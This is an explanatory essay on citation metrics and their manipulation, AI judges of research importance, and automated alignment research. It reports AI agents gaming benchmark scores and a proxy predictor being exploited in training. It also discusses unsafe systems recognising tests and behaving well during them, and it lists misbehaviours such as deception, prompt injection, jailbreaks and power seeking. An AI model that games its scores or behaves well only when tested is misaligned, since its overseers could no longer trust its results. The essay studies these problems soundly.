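Some researchers have tried to get more out of citations by looking at which papers authors cite together. If later authors cite a paper without citing the work it was built on, perhaps it has replaced that work. The disruption index turns this idea into a number between −1 and 1:

D = (i − j) / (i + j + k)

Here i is the number of later papers that cite the paper but none of its references, j is the number that cite both the paper and at least one of its references, and k is the number that cite at least one of its references but not the paper.

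Suppose six later papers cite the new paper but none of its references, two cite both, and twelve cite only the references. Then D = (6 − 2)/(6 + 2 + 12) = 0.2. A positive score is supposed to mean that the paper disrupted its field, and a negative score that it consolidated earlier work.

Park, Leahey and Funk (2023), in *Papers and patents are becoming less disruptive over time*, calculated the index from citations in the first five years after publication. Between 1945 and 2010 the average fell from 0.52 to 0.04 in the social sciences and from 0.36 to 0 in the physical sciences. The number of highly disruptive papers hardly changed, so the average fell because the number of other papers grew. Politicians and journalists took the result as evidence that science was slowing down.

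A gap in the database can produce a very high score. If the reference list of the paper in the example is missing, no later paper can appear to cite its references. All eight papers that cite it then count towards i, while j and k are both 0, so D rises from 0.2 to 1. If such gaps are more common for older papers, the average score will fall over time even if science has not changed.

In *Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science* (2024), Holst, Algaba and colleagues argue that errors in the data produced the measured decline. They found 972,161 papers with a disruptiveness score of exactly 1. A bug in the plotting software had left these papers out of the published charts of scores, but they still counted in the averages. Without them, the decline almost disappeared. In another database, 97% of the papers with a score of 1 had no recorded references.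 They looked up 100 of these, and 93 did have reference lists.

Park, Leahey and Funk (2025), in *Robust Evidence for Declining Disruptiveness*, reply that the second database is much worse than the one they used. About a fifth of the critics' sample was not research, including 456 *For Dummies* guides and books from the *Captain Underpants* series. Of the 100 papers the critics looked up, the original database contained 48 and had references for 45 of those. When Park and colleagues adjusted for papers without references, average disruptiveness still fell by 0.082, nearly as much as the gap between an average paper and a Nobel-winning one.

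*Nature* published both sides on 12 August 2026. By then the critics had softened their title to say that artefacts "can partially drive" the decline, although VUB, the Brussels university where most of them work, still announced that almost all of it disappears. A smaller decline probably remains. The defenders' own estimate is less than a quarter of the falls they first reported. They also adjusted for changes in citation habits, so missing references may not explain the whole difference.

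That decline could have arisen because papers now list more references than they used to, which increases both j and k. Alexander Petersen and colleagues argue that this "citation inflation" would lower the average score even if research had not become less disruptive, and The Economist reports that their reanalysis found a possible rise in disruptiveness between 2005 and 2015. *Is Innovation Becoming Less Disruptive?* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) lists 105 studies, most of which report a decline. Some used the text of patents or the sound of recorded music, so missing references cannot explain their results. But the three researchers who wrote the 2023 paper helped to compile the list, and many of the studies on it use versions of the same index.

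Even with perfect data, a high score is weak evidence of importance. A paper that only three later papers cite can score (2 − 1)/3 = 0.33. Using another study's data, Larrègue and Gingras ranked countries by their share of papers with positive scores. Iraq came first with 57.5% and Nigeria second with 56%, while China had 26.9%. They suspect that the index reflects local citation habits, such as citing national sources instead of international ones.

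An important paper can also score badly. Watson and Crick's paper scores 0.62, but Walter Kohn and Lu Jeu Sham's 1965 paper on calculating the behaviour of electrons scores −0.22, because later papers cited it together with the theorem it applied. Both papers led to Nobel Prizes. Park and colleagues say that both were important, so by their account the index separates two kinds of important work and cannot rank papers from trivial to important.

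### When careers depend on the count

Once citations affect jobs and money, people have a reason to produce them. Goodhart's law predicts that the counts will then become less informative.

Journal impact factors were a weak measure from the start because they are averages of very uneven numbers. If a journal publishes 100 papers, and one gets 500 citations while the others get one each, the average is 5.99. An evaluator who credited each paper with about six citations would be wrong about all of them. The chief editor of *Nature Chemistry*, who co-wrote the chemistry survey, has observed that most of the journal's papers get fewer citations than its impact factor suggests.

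Editors can raise their journal's impact factor by pressing authors to cite it, or by arranging for other journals to do so. In 2013 the company that then calculated impact factors suspended four Brazilian medical journals after articles in some of them cited the others in bulk. Brazil was judging its graduate programmes mainly by the impact factors of the journals where their members published, as Nassi-Calò notes, so Brazilian editors had a strong reason to raise theirs.

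Individuals can form citation rings too. Suppose ten researchers each write four papers a year, and each paper cites two papers by every other member. Each member gains 9 × 4 × 2 = 72 citations a year. All the papers could be correct, and checking their results would not expose the arrangement.

A citation ring can do even more for a member's h-index, the largest number h such that the scientist has h papers with at least h citations each. A scientist whose papers have 50, 9, 4, 3 and 1 citations has an h-index of 3. One more citation to the fourth paper would raise it to 4, while a thousand more to the first would not change it. A ring can therefore raise the index most efficiently by citing papers that have almost enough citations to count toward it.

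The h-index has become a worse guide to reputation. In *The h-index is no longer an effective correlate of scientific reputation*, Koltun and Hafner (2021) ranked 1,000 highly cited researchers in each of four fields by h-index and by scientific awards. In physics, the correlation between the two rankings fell from 0.34 in 2010 to 0.00 in 2019. The average correlation across all fields and both databases fell from 0.27 in 1989 to 0.16 in 2019.

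Koltun and Hafner connect this apparent case of Goodhart's law with changes in authorship, and do not show that anyone was cheating. Highly cited physicists had an average of 121 co-authors per paper in 2004 and 952 in 2019, because large experiments list every member on every paper. If 1,000 people write a paper that gets 1,000 citations, ordinary counting credits each of them with all 1,000. Dividing the citations among them credits each person with one. In 2019, an h-index calculated from divided citations had a correlation of 0.32 with awards, twice that of the ordinary h-index.

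Very large teams explain only part of the decline, which remained after Koltun and Hafner removed scientists who averaged more than 100 co-authors. Awards are also an imperfect standard, because committees may take decades to give them and may consider citations. Still, the h-index lost much of its value within 15 years of its invention, and deliberate manipulation may not have been the main reason.

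### What happens in a crowded field

Even if nobody tries to inflate a count, the number of papers in a field affects which ones receive attention. Chu and Evans (2021), in *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science*, analysed 1.8 billion citations among 90 million papers in 241 subjects. They found that citations become more concentrated as a field grows. In electrical and electronic engineering, the change was large:

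| Papers published per year | Share of citations to the top 1% | Share to the bottom 50% |
|---|---|---|
| About 10,000 | 8.6% | 43.7% |
| 50,000 | 11.9% | Just over 20% |
| 100,000 | 16.7% | Just over 20% |

The list of most cited papers also becomes more stable as a field grows. Chu and Evans compared the ranking of each field's 50 most cited papers in one year with the next year's. The correlation was about 0.25 in fields with 1,000 papers a year and 0.74 in fields with 100,000.

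They suggest two causes. One is that readers who face too many papers use familiar ones to make sense of the rest, so authors tie their work to the familiar ones. The other is that new ideas that arrive together compete for attention, and none gets enough to spread.

To see how the first cause could work, suppose every researcher reads 100 of the year's papers at random. In a field with 1,000 new papers, a colleague has a 10% chance of having read any new paper you mention. With 100,000 new papers, the chance is 0.1%, even though each researcher reads as much as before. Authors who want readers to recognise a reference will therefore choose an old, famous one.

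Chu and Evans acknowledge that they cannot rule out other explanations. Fields usually grow as they age, and an older field may have settled on its best ideas for good reasons. Chu and Evans found an effect of size beyond the effect of time, but nobody assigned fields to be large or small. The pattern is similar in biology, where *Large-scale investigation of the reasons why potentially important genes are ignored* found that scientists still neglect promising human genes they already have the tools to study. It lists many possible reasons, from research funding to the supply of laboratory materials.

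If field size is the cause, a large number of correct AI results could make important ones harder to notice. Chu and Evans estimate that papers that reached the top 0.1% of their field took a median of nine years to do so when the field published 1,000 papers a year, but less than one year when it published 100,000. This suggests that a paper in a crowded field rarely succeeds unless it does so quickly. The effect of more AI results would therefore probably depend on the kind of result. A solution to a famous problem can still succeed quickly, as the unit distance result did, but a useful new definition, whose value researchers discover gradually, would be more likely to be overlooked.

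But the study does not prove that this will happen. It covers papers by human researchers, whose numbers grew along with their output and who needed citations for their careers. AI systems could add results without adding such researchers, and software that can search every paper might bring neglected ones back into use, as ChatGPT did with old solutions to Erdős problems. Concentrated citations also don't prove that ideas have stopped changing, since a researcher may cite a famous paper out of habit but build on an obscure one.

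### References written by machines

Early evidence is mixed on whether AI will spread attention or concentrate it. In a 2025 study, Andres Algaba and colleagues asked the language model GPT-4o to suggest references for 10,000 papers, and it favoured highly cited work even more than human authors do. Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues found that scientists writing with AI help cited newer and less-cited work than other scientists did. Both results may be right, because a model without a search tool will tend to suggest the papers that appear most often in its training data, while a scientist with an AI search tool can find papers that few people know.

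Models also invent references. In January 2026 the AI-detection company GPTZero reported about 100 fabricated citations in roughly 50 of the 4,841 papers it had scanned from NeurIPS 2025. The affected papers were only about 1% of those scanned, but all had passed peer review. Software can catch invented references by looking each one up, but it is much harder to tell whether a real reference reflects any use of the cited paper.

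Citations are also now very easy to fake. In a 2025 study of citation sellers, Hazem Ibrahim and colleagues invented a scientist and had ChatGPT write 20 papers under that name, each citing the other 19. Google Scholar credited the scientist with 380 citations and an h-index of 19. The researchers also bought 50 citations from a seller for $300.

Those papers were fakes, but correct papers could do the same. Some manuscripts in OpenAI's October release cite one another where their results are connected, which is proper. But if each of the 722 manuscripts had cited ten others in the release, there would have been 7,220 citations before any outside mathematician had read any of them. Developers who reward an automated researcher for citations, or for a model's prediction of them, would have to exclude citations from the system's own papers, and probably from papers by other copies of the same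 model.

### Reforming research assessment

Three international initiatives try to reduce the influence of these numbers. In 2013, the San Francisco Declaration on Research Assessment (DORA) asked institutions to stop using journal impact factors to judge individual papers and scientists. The Leiden Manifesto, written by specialists in research metrics in 2015, leaves more room for metrics. Its ten principles include using them to support expert judgement, allowing for differences between fields, and regularly checking and updating the indicators. Institutions that join CoARA, a coalition formed in 2022, agree to base assessment mainly on qualitative judgement, with peer review at its centre.

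The objections to impact factors are sound, but dropping impact factors does not improve the judgement of peer reviewers, to whom these agreements give more weight. Reviewers often disagree about importance and are themselves influenced by the names of journals.

A statistical argument supports the Leiden approach of combining panel ratings with citation counts. Suppose a panel's rating and a citation count each have a correlation of 0.5 with importance, and their errors are unrelated. The average of the two, on a common scale, then has a correlation of 1/√2.5, or about 0.63. If the reviewers have already seen the count, their ratings will share some of its errors, and the average will gain less. An institution that wants the full benefit should therefore collect the ratings before looking up the citations.

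## Can AI models judge which research is worth doing?

An AI model can read far more of a field than any reviewer, and it can give an opinion on a paper that nobody has cited yet. Programmers have been trying since the 1970s to write programs that can judge which ideas are important, because a program that generates its own ideas needs a way to choose which ones to pursue.

### Programs that ranked their own ideas

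Douglas Lenat's 1976 Stanford doctoral thesis described a program called AM. AM began with about a hundred simple concepts, such as sets and lists, and about 250 rules of thumb. Some rules generated new concepts and others assigned points for interest, and AM worked on whichever task had the most points. One rule was to look at extreme cases, and AM arrived at the primes by applying it to numbers with very few divisors. It later proposed Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, but it could not prove anything.

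In 1984 Graeme Ritchie and Keith Hanna found discrepancies between the published accounts of AM and what was known of the program itself. They argued that some discoveries seemed to depend on special-purpose code, so readers could not tell how much the general rules had achieved. The same year, Lenat and John Seely Brown acknowledged that AM owed much to the programming language Lisp, in which small changes to a short program often produce another meaningful mathematical concept. AM rated importance using rules Lenat had written, and its starting point made good ideas easy to reach.

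Siemion Fajtlowicz's program Graffiti, written at the University of Houston in the 1980s, proposed inequalities about networks. It discarded any that were false for a network in its memory, but that still left far too many. So Fajtlowicz added a filter, which he called Dalmatian, that kept a new inequality only if it gave a tighter bound for at least one stored network than all the inequalities already kept.

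Suppose the program is searching for upper limits on the size of the largest group of people in a network who are all strangers to each other. It has stored three friendship networks: a triangle of three mutual friends, a star in which one person is friends with three others, and a line of four people. The largest groups of strangers in these networks have 1, 3 and 2 people, respectively.

| Proposed upper limit | Triangle | Star | Line | Decision |
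|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of people, minus 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 | Keep, as the first limit |
| Number of people | 3 | 4 | 4 | Discard, since it is never lower |
| Number of people, minus the fewest friends anyone has | 1 | 3 | 3 | Keep, since it is lower for the triangle |
| Number of people, minus the most separate pairs of friends | 2 | 3 | 2 | Keep, since it is lower for the line |

The second limit is true but adds nothing. After the fourth limit, the program has an exact answer for every stored network, so it stops until somebody supplies a network that breaks one of the limits or shows that the limits are too loose.

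This filter depends on the information the program already has, as a measure of importance should. Several well-known mathematicians worked on Graffiti's conjectures, and Fan Chung proved one about average distances in networks. But the filter measures only whether an inequality adds information about a quantity, and Fajtlowicz had already decided which quantities were worth knowing about when he chose them.

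Simon Colton's HR, a program developed at Edinburgh in the late 1990s and named after Hardy and Ramanujan, built new concepts from old ones and scored them on measures including novelty, simplicity, and the share of known examples a concept applied to. The user could set the weight of each measure. HR produced the concept of a number whose count of divisors is itself one of its divisors, such as 9, which has three divisors (1, 3 and 9). The concept applies to four of the first ten whole numbers. Colton published it as a machine invention, but two mathematicians had defined the same numbers in 1990 under another name.

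The ten abilities that Barkeshli and colleagues would require of an autonomous discovery system still include selecting a few interesting results and justifying the choice. Aggarwal, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering mathematical concepts through a multi-agent system*, note that interestingness is hard to reward directly, so builders have mostly relied on experts' intuitions about particular problems. Their system makes conjectures about surfaces and tries to prove them, then uses the results to guide its next conjectures. It recovered the idea behind Euler's formula, in which corners minus edges plus faces gives 2 for a cube (8 − 12 + 6). The researchers chose a concept that mathematicians already considered important, because nobody can define interestingness for new concepts. They also chose the data and the background knowledge, so Ritchie and Hanna's question about how much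 the designers contributed applies here too.

### Choosing between safety proposals

Modern language models don't need hand-written rules of thumb, because they have learned researchers' opinions from an enormous amount of text. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested how well such models predict which of two AI safety proposals an experienced researcher will prefer.

They started with 93 proposals that researchers had written for Anthropic's fellowship programme. Claude Opus 4.6 worked out questions that might have motivated these proposals, then wrote three new proposals for each of 45 questions. Ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience judged the proposals. Four of them scored each one from 1 (typical language-model output) to 5 (the standard of a full-time safety researcher). They then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

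The table gives the percentage of comparisons in which a researcher's preference matched that of a researcher from the other pair, who had not taken part in the discussion.

| Researcher's stated confidence | Before discussion | After discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56% | 46% |
| Medium | 49% | 42% |
| Strong | 59% | 68% |
| All | 53% | 49% |

Discussion did not raise agreement overall. Agreement rose from 53% to 68% only when Baig and colleagues combined discussion with a filter for strong confidence. The 68% comes from about 60 comparisons, so its margin of error is roughly 12 points.

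For the final test, they kept pairs of proposals that one researcher had scored at least two points apart, with strong confidence in both scores after discussion. They also limited each proposal to ten pairs. That left 92 pairs, and they estimate that other researchers agree on these 77% of the time. The estimate is rough because often no other researcher had scored both proposals in a pair, so they combined scores from different people. A more conventional calculation gives 83%, but covers only 50 of the pairs.

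The best of 19 models, Claude Fable 5, chose the preferred proposal 60% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The margin of error for each model is about 10 points. If all 19 models had guessed at random, there would have been about an even chance that at least one scored 60%, so the result is weak evidence that any of them can do the task. The newest model in the test came out in July 2026.

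Fable 5's score rose from 48% to 60% when it reasoned for longer, which is some evidence that its performance was not luck. On the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions, it scored 69% when the test included the questions and 61% when it didn't. On the 18 pairs whose proposals answered the same question, it scored 31% with the question and 47% without. The instructions told models not to reward a proposal for answering the question closely, but many did so anyway. Removing the question raised the average score of five leading models on these 18 pairs by 17 points.

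Filtering for agreement was reasonable because it makes the labels much better at separating good models from bad ones. Suppose every pair has a right answer and each researcher independently finds it with probability p. Two researchers then agree with probability p² + (1 − p)². If they agree 53% of the time, p is about 0.62, so a model that was always right would match only about 62% of the labels. With 77% agreement, it would match about 87%.

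But the filter leaves out most of the close calls that a funder would need help with, since only 65 of the 353 comparisons after discussion came from a researcher with strong confidence. One researcher supplied 38 of the 92 labels. Researchers may also agree because they follow the same fashion, and a model with better judgement would lose points whenever it disagreed with them. In the recorded discussions, 21% of disagreements came mainly from researchers weighting importance, novelty and feasibility differently, and giving a model more facts would not resolve those.

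### What counts as the right answer?

Other groups have used labels that are easier to collect than experts' opinions. Tong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, trained models to predict which of two papers has more citations. Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, used results on benchmarks, the standard tests AI researchers use to compare methods. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) also uses benchmark results, training much smaller models on 11,488 pairs of ideas.

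*Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?* (Bansal, Pareja and colleagues, 2026) asked five leading models to forecast the scores of experiments that the team ran itself. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested models' ability to propose ideas. It gave them the literature up to the end of 2025 and compared their proposals with the papers researchers published in 2026.

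| Right answer | Material | Best or average result |
|---|---|---|
| A researcher's confident preference | 92 pairs of safety proposals | 60% correct |
| The paper with clearly more citations | 1,000 pairs from the same field and period | 82.7% correct |
| The idea that won on more benchmarks | 1,585 pairs from conference papers | 77% correct |
| The measured change in a system's score | 269 ideas for improving it | Right direction 82% of the time |
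| The ideas a field went on to publish | More than 90,000 proposals | 18% of the rate at which human papers match each other |

These figures do not show that citations are easier to predict than experts' preferences, because the pairs differ in difficulty. Tong and colleagues used only pairs with a large gap in citations. Their citation judge also predicted other kinds of approval well, picking the paper with the better peer-review score 88.5% of the time and the one with more online attention 86.3% of the time. It has therefore learned something general about what researchers like. But if reviewers and citing authors both favour fashionable topics, the judge may have learned to recognise which topics are fashionable.

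How closely a model's ideas match what a field publishes next is also a questionable measure of their quality. Zhong and colleagues asked 11 experienced reviewers to rate a sample of the proposals and papers without knowing which were which. Llama 4 Scout's ideas matched the human papers most often but received the lowest overall rating, 22.5 out of 100. DeepSeek-V4-Flash's ideas matched very few of the papers but received 46.9, close to the papers' 49.5.

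Proposals that matched no human paper scored lower on expected success than proposals that matched one (47 against 54), so most were probably not neglected opportunities. The reviewers correctly guessed that a proposal was AI-written in 86% of cases, which may have affected their ratings.

Experimental results are the most objective labels here, because which method scored higher doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. But they don't show whether the research was worth doing, since a method can win on every benchmark in a paper even if nobody needs what the benchmarks measure.

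### What happens when a system trains against the judge?

A judge trained on any of these labels also learns their errors. How much harm this does depends on whether developers use the judge to choose among existing ideas or to train a system that produces new ones.

Suppose a judge's score is the sum of an idea's importance and its surface appeal, which vary independently and by the same amount. If the judge picks the best of 1,000 ideas, the winner will typically be about 2.3 standard deviations above average in both importance and appeal. The choice is imperfect but much better than random.

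Suppose a system can learn to write ideas that score well, and the same effort adds either one point of importance or three points of appeal. Training for the score will direct the effort towards appeal, since that raises the score three times as fast. The judge's scores will keep rising even if the ideas become no more important. The teacher's bonus based on students' test results has the same problem.

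Tong and colleagues trained a system that reads a paper and proposes a follow-up. They rewarded each idea according to how often their citation judge preferred it to the system's other attempts. Three other language models compared the trained system's ideas with those it proposed before training, and preferred the new ones 81.5% of the time. But a version trained with a judge that had never learned from citations also won 73% of its comparisons, so much of the improvement may have come from learning what language models generally prefer. Tong and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation that nobody carried out any of the ideas.

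In *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026), researchers trained one model to propose changes to the way small language models learn. Running every proposal would have been too expensive, since they estimated that 25,600 proposals could cost more than $16 million. They instead rewarded the proposer with the gains that a second model predicted, based on records of 100 real experiments. The researchers also ran experiments of their own, so their results show how the second model performed as a judge.

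Early in training, this predictor ranked pairs of proposals correctly 72% of the time. By the end, its accuracy had fallen to 37%, which is worse than guessing. The predictor had not changed, but the proposer had moved towards ideas that the predictor overrated. For example, one change to how a model family called NanoChat learns made the models worse, although the predictor had forecast an improvement. That change rose from 30% to 79% of the proposals for NanoChat.

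Lin and colleagues remedied this by periodically running the proposals that the predictor rated most highly and adding the real results to its records. The predictor's final accuracy was then 61%, and the harmful NanoChat change fell to 8% of proposals. Testing random proposals instead led to much smaller gains (10.8 against 17.1, in thousandths of a bit per byte, a measure of how well a model predicts text). A fixed predictor with the same number of real results still achieved an average gain of 14.8 at that stage, so a flawed predictor can be useful if training stops early enough.

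*The Greatness of Science Cannot Be Planned* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar argument for independent checks, comparing automated research to fuzz testing. A fuzzer looks for faults in software by feeding it altered inputs, most of which cause no failure. To choose what to try next, it records which parts of the program each input reaches and keeps the inputs that reach new parts. A separate detector checks for faults. Reaching new code is a useful guide but doesn't prove there is a bug.

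He and colleagues argue that automated research should separate guidance from certification in the same way. They cite an analysis of agents that build machine-learning systems and submit whichever version scores best on their own checks. If the agents had submitted the version that did best on the hidden test, their medal rate would have been 9 to 13 percentage points higher.

Applied to importance, this suggests letting a learned judge guide the search while a panel of experts assesses a sample of the results. The experts' ratings would never be used in training. The comparison is weaker here than in software, because a crash is much easier to recognise than an important idea. He and colleagues also limit their argument to searching within a problem already set, so it does not explain how an agent should decide that a different problem would be better.

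### Could outcomes teach better judgement than opinions?

There are good reasons to expect AI judges to improve. In 2025 Wen and colleagues found that leading models did no better than chance at predicting which of two ideas would score higher on benchmarks, but one that they fine-tuned on past results did better. In October 2026 Bansal and colleagues found that Claude Opus 5.5, with no such training, correctly predicted whether a change would help 82% of the time. The tasks differ, so comparing the two results doesn't directly measure progress. The stronger models in the newer study also improved when they reasoned for longer, as Fable 5 did on the safety proposals.

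These forecasts are already good enough to reduce the number of experiments researchers need to run. Opus 5.5's predictions accounted for about half the variation in outcomes (R² = 0.49). Under a simple statistical model, choosing the idea with the highest predicted outcome from a large set would capture about 70% (√0.49) of the gain available from the best idea. However, the model's accuracy varied widely between tasks, and it underestimated large effects, which researchers most want to find.

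A model can also beat human judges without being very accurate. Wen and colleagues asked 25 researchers in language processing to predict the winner for 45 pairs of ideas in areas they knew. The majority vote of five researchers was right 48.9% of the time, which shows no sign of doing better than chance, while the trained model was right 64.4% of the time. With only 45 pairs, each figure has a margin of error of about 14 points, so the size of the model's lead is uncertain.

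So a judge trained on outcomes may well overtake people at predicting what will work. But whether a project is worth doing also depends on how much its success would matter. In the earlier example, a judge that predicted success perfectly, and considered nothing else, would always recommend the peripheral questions over the central ones.

The same forecasts become useful once somebody supplies the values. In that example, the values made the central questions the better choice. A laboratory could train a model to estimate the probabilities from real experiments and ask people for the values, which need only be accurate enough to rank the questions correctly.

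Baig and colleagues asked five models which proposal in each pair would matter more for safety if somebody completed it. The answers correlated strongly with the models' own overall preferences (0.56 to 0.83) but only weakly with the preferences of experienced researchers (0.07 to 0.23). The researchers' preferences correlated better with the models' ratings of novelty (0.36 to 0.51). The researchers could be wrong about what matters, and they were judging the whole proposal, including its methods. But a laboratory that used these models to decide what matters would be relying on judgments of importance that the researchers mostly did not share.

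## What does this mean for having AI do alignment research?

Some AI developers plan to have AI systems do much of the research on making later systems safe. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith gives the main reason in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025). AI may greatly speed up work on more capable systems. If alignment research still depends on human researchers, who are slow and scarce, they may not have time to make those systems safe.

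*Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) sketches how such a programme might work. Developers start with an AI agent they have good reason to trust. Many copies of it work with human researchers on aligning the next, slightly more capable agent. They combine their results into an overall safety assessment, which estimates the probability that the new agent is not scheming (covertly pursuing a hidden objective). If the estimate is high enough, the developers deploy the new agent, which then helps to assess its successor.

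AI agents could produce far more research than people can redo by hand, so developers would have to rely heavily on checks, such as rerunning an experiment, scoring a trained model on held-out tests, or having a proof assistant check a theorem. The objection to having AI do alignment research this way is that every result could pass its check while the results together showed little about whether an advanced system is safe.

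In alignment research, a result matters to the extent that it should change a decision about training or releasing a system. The developer in the earlier deployment example thought a system had a 0.9 probability of being safe and needed about 0.909 to deploy it. Suppose the system now passes an honesty test. If 99% of safe systems pass and only 10% of unsafe ones do, the probability rises to 0.989 and the developer should deploy. But if unsafe systems usually recognise the test and behave well during it, perhaps 95% of them pass too. The probability then rises only to 0.904, and the developer should still not deploy.

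In both cases, other teams could repeat the test and see the system pass every time. The cases differ in how often unsafe systems pass, which teams cannot learn by repeating the test on this system.

### Tests that are too dangerous to run

The most direct way to find out whether an advanced system is safe would be to give it a chance to do serious harm and see what it does, but the test could cause that harm. Charlie Griffin of the UK AI Security Institute calls tasks with this problem "unsafe to verify" in *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities* (2026). Researchers often have to accept less direct feedback to stay safe. Giving a new drug to a patient directly tests whether it works, but the patient may die. An experiment in a petri dish is safe, but its result may not hold for patients.

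Developers who want more capable AI face an easier trade-off. They could have a system trade with imaginary money, then with real money, and eventually let it run a company. Each step gives more direct feedback at a higher financial and legal risk, but developers can usually survive a failure and try again. Even a research idea that is hard to judge by itself will eventually affect benchmark scores or profits. Griffin claims only that this feedback is fairly safe to collect, and the more capable system may still be dangerous.

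Alignment research may have no comparable way to learn whether a result matters. Nobody can release a misaligned superintelligence as a test and correct it after the catastrophe. Safer substitutes include experiments on weaker models and expert opinion on whether the research looks good, but either could be misleading. Mathematicians can wait decades to learn whether a theorem matters and lose little if they guessed wrong, but a developer who misjudges a safety result may be unable to correct the mistake.

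How serious this is depends on how much each system differs from the last, which Griffin lists as an open disagreement. If the differences are small, experience with one model is fairly direct evidence about the next. But if a model suddenly gains a new ability, such as recognising when it is being tested, earlier results could stop applying before anyone notices.

### The weak-to-strong study

Researchers can safely study small versions of the problem. In weak-to-strong supervision, a weak model helps train a stronger one, standing in for people who supervise AI systems smarter than themselves. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues, April 2026) reports giving this problem to nine agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.

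The teacher was a model with half a billion parameters, and the student had four billion. On the main task, they had to predict which of two chatbot replies people preferred. The agents looked for ways to train the student well without seeing the correct answers. Their score was the "performance gap recovered", or PGR:

PGR = (student's score − teacher's score) / (best score − teacher's score)

The best score is what the student achieves when it trains on the correct answers. Suppose the teacher is right 60% of the time and the best score is 80%. A student that is right 75% of the time has a PGR of 15/20 = 0.75. A PGR of 0 means the student is no better than its teacher, and 1 means it does as well as if it had trained on the correct answers.

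Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers and reached a PGR of 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 within five days, using 800 combined hours of work and about $18,000 in computing and model fees.

That is a large improvement, though the comparison favours the agents. If the two researchers worked eight-hour days, they spent about 112 hours on the problem, a seventh of the agents' total. The agents could also submit unlimited attempts for scoring on the test data, so some of their lead may come from selecting methods that happened to suit those data.

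The agents' methods only partly carried over to other tasks. The researchers applied two of the best ones, unchanged, to new data. The better one had a PGR of 0.94 at judging answers to math problems and 0.47 at judging code, about twice the human baseline for code. The other reached 0.75 on math but made the student worse than its teacher on code. It relied on the student's untrained guesses, which were much less accurate for code.

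Wen and colleagues also tried one of the agents' methods on Claude Sonnet 4, with the training systems Anthropic uses for its commercial models. The gain was half a point, small enough to be chance. *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), Anthropic's summary of the study, calls this the agents' most effective method, but the technical report describes one that had scored 0.78 on the small models. The trial tested only one method and scored answers in a simple way, so it is weak evidence that the agents' work cannot help large models. It does show that a method with a high PGR on small models may not clearly improve a large one.

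People had chosen the question, the models, the data and the metric. They also gave each agent a different, deliberately vague starting direction. Without these directions, the agents soon settled on similar ideas and made less progress, although they still reached almost three times the human score. Anthropic says it chose a problem "unusually well-suited to automation" because the problem had a single objective measure of success.

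Wen and colleagues expect the bottleneck in alignment research to move from proposing and testing ideas to designing evaluations. They also suggest that agents may not need research taste if they can cheaply try many different ideas. The study supports this second suggestion for finding methods that raise a given score, but it gives no evidence about choosing the score, which the agents never had to do. How much the PGR of 0.97 should reassure a developer depends on how closely a small model teaching a larger one resembles people supervising a system smarter than themselves, which PGR does not measure.

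### Ten kinds of misbehaviour

A follow-up in August 2026, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner), used measures closer to what developers worry about in deployed models. For each of ten kinds of misbehaviour, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method, applied it to a small model for about half an hour, and used the score to plan its next attempt.

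People chose three to five benchmarks for each kind of misbehaviour. On each benchmark, the researchers measured how far the method closed the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect score. They combined these figures using a geometric mean, which is low if any one figure is low. A method that closed 80% of the gap on two benchmarks and none of it on a third would have an ordinary average of 53% but a geometric mean of 0.

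| Misbehaviour | What the model does | Gap closed by the best method |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Exploits a proxy for the goal instead of doing what the user wants | 96% |
| Deception | States what it privately knows to be false when under pressure | 82% |
| Prompt injection | Obeys instructions hidden in the data it processes | 79% |
| Jailbreaks | Complies with a harmful request in an adversarial disguise | 67% |
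| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group influence what it writes | 60% |
| Privacy violation | Reveals or acts on personal information where it should not | 57% |
| Power seeking | Takes harmful or covert actions for an unneeded advantage | 41% |
| Hallucination | Makes claims that a source does not support | 40% |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it does not know | 39% |
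| Sycophancy | Gives in to a user's false belief | 26% |

For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety proposed methods for seven of the ten. Each had up to eight hours. The agents' best method beat the best human proposal on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. For deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap on average over several runs, while the human proposals averaged 20%. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, and the researchers received $150 an hour.

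The people could not test and revise their ideas, though, and the agents' figure is the best of about 150 scored attempts, so Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison. They see it as evidence for a division of labour in which people choose or build the benchmarks, agents search for promising methods, and people refine what the agents find.

These methods generalised better than those from April. For all ten kinds of misbehaviour, the top method also improved the score on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The gains persisted on models between 1.8 and 4.7 times as large. The trained models behaved better in nearly all the tests with Petri, a tool that simulates conversations designed to provoke misbehaviour.

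The researchers also tried a production model, asking Claude Sonnet 5 to create training data for an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet had most of its alignment training. In about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, Sonnet 5 found data that closed 65% of the gap on a Petri audit covering all ten problems. The released Opus 4.8, after Anthropic's full alignment training, had closed 72%. This is much more impressive than the half-point gain in April, but Sonnet 5 was using the Petri score to guide its search, so the 65% is not a result on an unseen test. Chen and colleagues say the result does not directly apply to overall alignment.

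As in April, people had chosen both the problems and the measures. Starting an agent from a human researcher's idea did not improve its results, so the agents may already need little guidance on how to raise a score. The choice of scores still mattered, because when agents worked with only one benchmark, their methods did not carry over to other tests. In both studies, some agents tried to raise their scores without solving the problem, and the researchers excluded the attempts they caught.

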